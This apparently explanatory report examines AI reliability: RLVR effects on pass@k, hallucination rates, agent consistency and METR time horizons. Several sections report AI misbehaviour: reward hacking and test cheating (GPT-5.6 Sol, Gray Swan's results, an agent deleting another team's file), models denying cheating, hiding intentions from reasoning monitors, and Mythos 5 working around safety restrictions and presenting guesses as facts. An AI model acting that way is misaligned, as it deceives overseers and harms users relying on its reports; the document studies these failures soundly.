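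*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@256 can fall even while a model gains abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. The practice can still narrow the model's range of approaches, so that it no longer solves some other problems. Pass@256 can improve only on problems with no successes, and the model learns nothing from those under GRPO.

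Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers also trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. With no successes to reinforce, this training could only push the model away from its failures, yet it raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports similar results in programming. Its method, which relies on suppressing failed attempts, still outperformed the original model at 512 attempts, while GRPO did worse than the original.

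What a model learned first may also limit what it learns later. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common than others. When they then applied reinforcement learning, the networks kept relying on what they had learned about the common digits. Practice on the rare digits at first widened the range the networks could handle, but too much of it made them forget the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. They think it explains the conflicting results, because forgetting hides the gains on familiar tasks, such as standard mathematics, but not on unfamiliar ones, where a model has little to forget.

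Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 reasoning-related patterns of internal activity that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true because the papers examined different parts of the process.

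The two descriptions also overlap more than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on simple steps lets a model complete chains of reasoning that were previously out of reach. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a solution with ten independent steps about 0.6% of the time. If practice raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution about 60% of the time. Users would say the model had gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

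Developers can also teach a model approaches that are missing from its own attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new approach. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

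The upper bound that Yue and colleagues proposed therefore fits some training methods better than others. Most of this research used small models, far weaker than the systems that have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures. We can't tell from the proofs alone how much of those systems' ability came from reinforcement learning.

### Why the first attempt matters most

This dispute matters less than it seems for unchecked work, because a person who uses a model's output without checking it gets only one attempt. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will probably produce a correct solution in 256 attempts, but nobody can pick it out without checking. Training that only makes the model usually succeed where it rarely did before still gives this person what they need.

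Chen and colleagues trained a model for 20 passes through the same set of mathematical problems. The share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

Concentration can also entrench a mistake. Yang describes two competition problems that a model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each before ProRL's training. After the training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Separate halves of the attempts gave nearly the same results, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Yang attributes such cases to the kinds of mistake the original model makes. If its wrong answers are scattered, training can gather its attempts around the right one, but if they cluster around one wrong answer, training can make that answer dominant.

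In Yang's tests, 2% to 3% of the problems that the original models could solve became locked in this way. More than 99% of the attempts at these problems finished normally with a clearly marked answer, so their form didn't reveal the error. Even when Yang gave the trained model the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) long, it still failed on most of the locked problems.

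The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues shows why this is a problem for unchecked use. Before training, both competition problems scored 0.61 because the model nearly always failed them. After training, the problem it usually solves scores 0.41, and the one it never solves scores 1. Someone who ran the model several times and trusted it when the answers agreed would accept the wrong answer to the second problem every time. Training improves average accuracy but makes agreement between attempts a less trustworthy sign of a correct answer.

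### When wrong work passes the check

Training reinforces any attempt that passes the tests, even one that exploits a flaw in them. If that attempt is the only one in eight to pass, it gets the full +2.65. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way the developer didn't intend.

A check that wrongly passes even a small share of bad attempts can do a lot of damage on hard problems. Suppose it passes 2% of them. On problems that the model solves half the time, only about 2% of the passing attempts are bad. On problems that it solves 1% of the time, about two-thirds of the passing attempts are bad, so training mostly reinforces mistakes. A check that works well for routine tasks may therefore be far too weak for problems at the edge of a model's ability, where superhuman work begins.

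*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a recent case in which the software company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Another model reviewed the records and classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had found instead of working out itself. These fixes passed the tests and might be useful to a programmer, but new bugs have no published fixes to find, so the score overstated how well Claude would handle new bugs.

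The evaluator METR ran into a similar problem when it tried to estimate the longest task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

Newer models from the same companies cheat much less, at least in one set of tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 evaluation in which the safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

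The lower rates show that reward hacking doesn't have to grow with ability. But the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also may not hold for harder work. Rogero cites a benchmark in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and said it was wrong in less than half of cases. Developers get better results by closing loopholes in the tests, according to Rogero. They can also monitor the notes a model writes while it reasons. But if they train the model to satisfy the monitor, it may learn to hide its intentions from the monitor and keep cheating.

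### What remains of the coverage argument

Where a good verifier exists, the model can produce its own examples, so a lack of human examples is no longer a reason to expect unreliable results.

Coverage still matters, but it now depends on which tasks a model has practised. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarises a 2026 interview in which Karpathy says that models "fly" on the kinds of task included in their reinforcement learning and struggle outside them. His example is a model that could rework a very large program but advised him to walk to a car wash. The gaps now depend partly on what developers include, and developers can fill some of them by building new practice tasks. Whether skill also spreads to tasks without a verifier is a separate question.

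The kind of verifier also affects how far practice removes the need for trust. An answer key works only for problems that somebody has already solved, so on a new problem the model's reliability depends on how well its practice carries over. In the run that Chen and colleagues describe, success on the practice problems kept rising after the fifth pass, from 69% to 77%, but success on separate test problems stayed at about 72%. Tests and proof checkers work without a known answer, so people can use them to check new work, and the model's mistakes then matter only if the check misses them.

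## How often do strong models still get things wrong?

Most work has no proof checker or complete set of tests, so anyone who uses a model's output unchecked depends on the model's own error rate. That rate varies widely between tasks. In late 2026, the best model correctly answers about three-quarters of the questions in a very hard academic exam, but software maintainers would reject about half the changes it proposes in a demanding programming test.

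### Facts from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how well models recall facts and how readily they decline questions they can't answer correctly. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark and updated it in October 2026. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score.

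Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, first. The model got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. It declined the remaining 9% or answered them only in part.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. In September, it reported rates of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Combining these rates with each model's accuracy gives the share of all questions it got wrong.

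| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, even though most models score lower on the new version of the test. The comparison is not exact, because Artificial Analysis (2026) also corrected ambiguous and faulty questions, which can cause right answers to be marked wrong.

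Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors because it has more knowledge, not because it declines to answer more often. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining. This hallucination rate was only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, so that model got less than 4% of all the questions wrong. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, 8%, and is far too small to store many facts.

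Which model is better for unchecked use depends on how much harm an error does. The net score subtracts one point per error, so a guess is worthwhile whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Under the 90% confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues describe, an error loses nine points, and Fable 5.2's answers would earn 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon would score above zero if it got at least 27 of the 100 right. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it were told about the larger penalty, so these answers don't show how it would do under that rule.

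Models that know more have often guessed more too. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT. The early models often avoided answering. The larger, more heavily trained ones gave more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that sounded sensible. People who checked the answers often missed these errors, and the models made some even on easy questions.

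Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have shown the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Claude Opus 5 was 7 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The same happened in September with Fable 5.1, whose extra errors cancelled out its extra right answers. The results for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon show that stronger models don't have to make this trade-off. One reduced its errors by knowing more, and the other rarely guesses.

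These rates overstate how often models get ordinary facts wrong, because Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy and because the models answer from memory. Leaked questions do not seem to have made the rates too low, since net scores on the published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Hard questions and ordinary jobs

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name now scores 74.2% with tools, compared with 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

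The missing quarter is not a typical error rate, because the exam's makers selected questions that the models of the time could not answer. Few people could answer many of them either. The score also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, and some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on this set.

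Experts make many mistakes on hard questions too. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get 65% of it right, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with access to the web, and random guessing would get 25%. Someone without the relevant training who had to check a model's answers to such questions would do only slightly better than chance.

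Results on practical work are lower. FrontierCode 2.0 gives agents programming tasks from real projects and grades whether a maintainer, someone who looks after the project's code, would accept their changes. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. Not all the failures are bugs, because a maintainer may reject working code that is untidy or hard to maintain, but such code still needs more work before anyone can use it.

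The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Better than a physician and wrong in one case in six

A system can be superhuman at a task and still be wrong too often to go unchecked. If a diagnostic system were right in 83% of very hard cases and general physicians were right in 36%, the system would still be wrong in 17% of those cases.

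In 100 such cases, the system would miss 17 diagnoses and the physicians would miss 64, so a patient who had to choose between them should choose the system. But a hospital deciding whether to act on the system's diagnoses without a further test has to consider the 17 it would miss.

Review by a physician would not necessarily reduce that number. If one of these physicians overruled the system whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 36%, because every final diagnosis would be the physician's. A reviewer helps only by recognising which disagreements the system got wrong, or by ordering a test that can settle them.

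### The same task five times

An average score doesn't show whether a system would succeed again on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues studied this in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24, such as wrong answers in the key.

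Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions and collected further measurements:

- **Wording.** They gave the agent five rephrased versions of each instruction.
- **Faults.** They made tools and logins fail with a probability of 20%.
- **Formats.** They changed the names of tools and the layout of data, such as the way dates appear.
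- **Confidence.** After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.
- **Rules.** They used a language model to look for violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. If rephrasing the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to wording is 0.9.

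Predictability includes discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5. Its owner knows that a fifth of the results are wrong, but not which ones. The owner needs good discrimination to inspect only the doubtful results and leave most unchecked.

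Recent models, especially Claude, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they fail overall. Discrimination, the ability to identify which tasks they failed, improved on τ-bench but not on the more open-ended GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

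Consistency remained low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Tool failures and changed formats had little effect on most models. Rephrased instructions hurt performance more, although the latest models were somewhat less sensitive to them.

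A model's consistency score can fall even when the model improves. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40. It gets the top consistency score of 1. If a new version solves those 40 tasks half the time, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but its consistency falls to 0.6. Users are better off with the new version, provided they can cope with the variation. Some of the flat trend in consistency could therefore come from models that have half-learned new tasks. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a model that fails the same tasks every time scores well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different cause, that larger models know more ways to approach a task.

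The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the accuracy score by nearly 4 percentage points. A language model judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, so agents in ordinary use may vary more than these did.

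### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that never fails is also consistent, so reliability might come automatically as models improve. The formula implies that an agent with an average success rate of a must have a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)².

| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
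| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

At 90% accuracy, the two extremes are insurance systems A and B. One fails on all foreign-currency claims, and the other fails at random. At 99% accuracy, systems can differ little in this way, so high accuracy does guarantee high consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that models are far from this point on realistic tasks and will remain so, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker for routine work such as processing insurance claims, which does not get harder as models improve. It is stronger for superhuman work, because people will give models harder problems, where success is less certain, once they master the current ones.

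High accuracy also doesn't show which results are wrong. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time but can't tell its failures from its successes, finding the one mistake in a hundred results may mean checking all of them.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, while the stricter pass^k requires all k runs to succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 72.9%. Pass@3 suits a user who can recognise a good result, but pass^3 is more relevant to a company that runs the same job every day without looking at the output.

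*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 14 models, running each model three times on 161 office-style tasks, such as coordinating several online services, and on 38 consultations with a simulated client. The results for five of the models were as follows.

| Model | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all three times | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 70.4% | 12.0% |
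| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 67.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 60.3% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 57.8% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. But it scores almost 13 percentage points lower on pass^3, which requires all three attempts to succeed, because it solved a quarter of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

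Opus 4.6 failed mostly on the same tasks each time. It solved 70% of the tasks in all three runs and 18% in none. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, its pass@3 of 82.4% would imply a chance of about 44% per run and a pass^3 of only about 9%. Its owner could use testing to find many of the tasks it fails and send those to a person. Three runs are too few to certify the tasks it solved every time, though, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass three times in a row 73% of the time.

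The failures do not share an obvious cause. Ye and colleagues classified 648 cases in which a model failed the same office task three times. The five most common kinds of failure each accounted for more than 14% of the cases, so fixing any one kind would still leave most of the failures. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 2.5%.

In the consultations, the client revealed important information only gradually. Models that asked precise questions in a sensible order did better. Question quality, measured this way, explained 76% of the differences in pass^3 between models, while the number of exchanges explained less than 1%. Some unreliable advice may therefore come from failing to ask for missing facts rather than from reasoning poorly about the known ones. A correlation across 13 models cannot prove this, because a generally better model may both ask better questions and give better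 answers.

Ye and colleagues also made the online services return errors or respond slowly, as real ones sometimes do. As the probability of a fault on each call rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 barely changed in the three models they tested, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues, who found that agents cope well with faults. But Rabanser and colleagues used a fault rate of 20% and measured average accuracy, which falls less than pass^3 when an agent succeeds on two runs out of three. A fault rate of 60% is also extreme.

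The pass rates count any run that scored more than 0.75 out of 1 as a success, so an agent could leave part of the work undone and still pass. On the other hand, the models are several versions old. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2% of the office tasks in all three runs (pass^3), up from 70.8% for Opus 4.6, but about a quarter of the tasks still went wrong at least once.

### Agents that overstate what they have done

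People who don't inspect an agent's work usually rely on its report of what it did. That report may contain errors that the agent's accuracy score doesn't capture. To avoid relying on such reports, Ye and colleagues recorded the agents' actions, the logs of the services they used and the state of the files afterwards, which is more evidence than most users collect.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. The review identified six recurring patterns of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts, and worked around safety restrictions when it should have stopped to ask why they existed. Because the company was looking for failures, the review doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. But it shows that a very capable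 model can fail through carelessness, which training for ability alone may not fix.

According to Anthropic, the newer Fable 5.2 critically reviews its own work on long projects and flags results that it can't reproduce. This behavior would address some of the failures in Mythos 5, but the description comes from the company's sales material and gives no rate.

Claims can also overstate how good or original the work is. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. In safety testing, Anthropic also had participants use Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scientific tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 27 of the 32 participants said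 they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days.

The same evaluation found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. An expert may recognise that an idea is old, but a reader who needed the model to produce it probably won't.

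## Do errors add up over long tasks?

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model must complete 100 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and fails the task if any step goes wrong. If its errors are independent and it never repairs them, it will succeed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
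| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Engineers call 99% "two nines" and 99.9% "three nines". In the table, each extra nine lets the agent take about ten times as many steps with the same overall chance of success. Karpathy, who also worked on Tesla's self-driving cars, describes progress in such systems as a "march of nines", in which each nine takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, so if the product needs five, four-fifths of the work remains. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and other technologies may not follow it.

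Errors multiply like this only when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that solves 1,000 separate problems with 99% accuracy leaves about ten wrong answers, but the other 990 are still good. In a single project with 1,000 dependent steps, the same error rate ruins nearly every attempt.

The 37% also holds only if the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. Such repairs are easier in programming, where a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, than in a business plan, where a wrong assumption produces no error message. Agents also miss easy chances to recover, as Mythos 5 did when it skipped simple checks. A person or another system can also stop a mistake from spreading by checking the work between steps.

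Errors also don't have to be independent. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate on each, an agent could complete 99% of its runs if its errors all fell in the same few runs, or none if it made exactly one error in every run. The error rate per step therefore isn't enough to predict how an agent will do on a long task, so someone has to test the agent on whole tasks.

### How METR measures time horizons

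METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Experienced software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt the tasks. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.
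2. An agent attempts each task six times, and an automatic check scores the results. Reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. That person is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and somebody who already knew it might need much less time.

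METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks. The 50% horizon doubled every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes.

Progress was then faster than forecast, and the test could no longer measure it precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contains few tasks that this model can't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had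 timed people on only five of those.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment.

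### Succeeding half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that a 50% success rate is little evidence of dependable work. METR largely agrees. Its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate tasks of that length. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more.

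METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for GPT-5. METR published the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, before it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
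|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons seems to be widening, which would mean that the tasks models complete reliably are falling further behind those they complete about half the time. But errors in the data on how long the tasks take humans could explain part of this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that such errors tend to lower the 80% horizon and, for the most capable models, raise the 50% horizon. If METR has labelled some four-hour tasks as one-hour tasks, a model's failures on them make it look less reliable on one-hour tasks than it is. Over the longer run, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects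 the same at higher levels of reliability.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the 3/n rule, establishing a 99% success rate at a single task length would take about 300 tasks of that length without a failure, more than the entire test contains. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result, because even a perfect agent would score only 99% if 1% of the tasks had a faulty scoring program.

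A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, including those at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50% chance of success, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Much of its unreliability is therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as with insurance system A, though six runs are too few to establish that it is reliable on any one task.

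### A half-life for AI agents

To estimate the horizons that METR doesn't measure, researchers need a rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed the simplest one from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays in the same way as a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

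S(t) = (½)^(t/T₅₀)

S(t) is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's work correctly.

This rule predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a quarter, which is within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by another ten.

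Ord's rule also gives a mathematical version of Karpathy's march of nines. Adding a nine of reliability on tasks of a given length requires a horizon ten times as long. That takes 3.3 doublings, so each nine takes the same amount of time if the doubling rate holds. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had found by early 2025, each nine takes about two years. At the later pace of 131 days per doubling, it takes about 14 months.

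People didn't fit the constant-hazard rule. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance on a 12-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from averaging over people of different ability, since the least skilled fail early and the successes on long tasks come from the others.

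### A better fit, and a worse result for short tasks

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible rule, the Weibull distribution. It has a second parameter, k, which describes how the hazard changes:

S(t) = (½)^((t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's rule. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that this probably overturns the constant-hazard rule. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but k had changed little over the years.

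A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for tasks longer than the 50% horizon it is. For shorter tasks it has the opposite effect. Two agents with the same 50% horizon fail equally often by that point, so the one with the lower k must do more of its failing early. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln ½)^(1/k)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, the two rules give very different answers.

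| Success rate required | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The table is illustrative and doesn't describe an actual model. Hamilton fitted k to models up to Claude Opus 4.5, and METR cannot yet measure a 40-hour horizon reliably. Still, the table shows how an agent could complete a week's work half the time and yet reach two nines (99% reliability) only on tasks that take a person a couple of minutes. With k = 0.6, each further nine divides the horizon by 46, so gaining a nine takes 5.5 doublings of the horizon instead of 3.3.

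METR's S-shaped log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". All of these curves fit the measurements closely, but most of those measurements are far from 99%.

Ord also found it puzzling that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. A lower k, closer to the human value, would fully explain this, but Hamilton's estimate of the model's k was close to those for other models. The discrepancy may be noise, since there are so few data points for each model.

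How long a task takes a human may be a poor measure of how difficult it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

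The 99% horizons in the table, 2 minutes and 35 minutes, are almost exactly at the two ends of that flat stretch. If a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one, a tiny change in the model's success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end to the other.

The hazard can fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents don't settle in or learn from their mistakes as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 1%. About 26% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 17% of the survivors fail in the second, because most of the survivors are working on the easy tasks. METR's data can't show whether agents also improve during a task, because the curves compare success on tasks of different lengths and don't show when runs fail. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved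 suggests that differences in difficulty explain at least part of the falling hazard.

If so, the two-minute figure is too low for an owner who can tell the kinds apart. On the easy kind in this example, the agent could work for an hour and still succeed 99% of the time.

### Judging models by what people achieve

People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. Over the period it studied, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the horizon set at a 50% success rate. The trend pointed to human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

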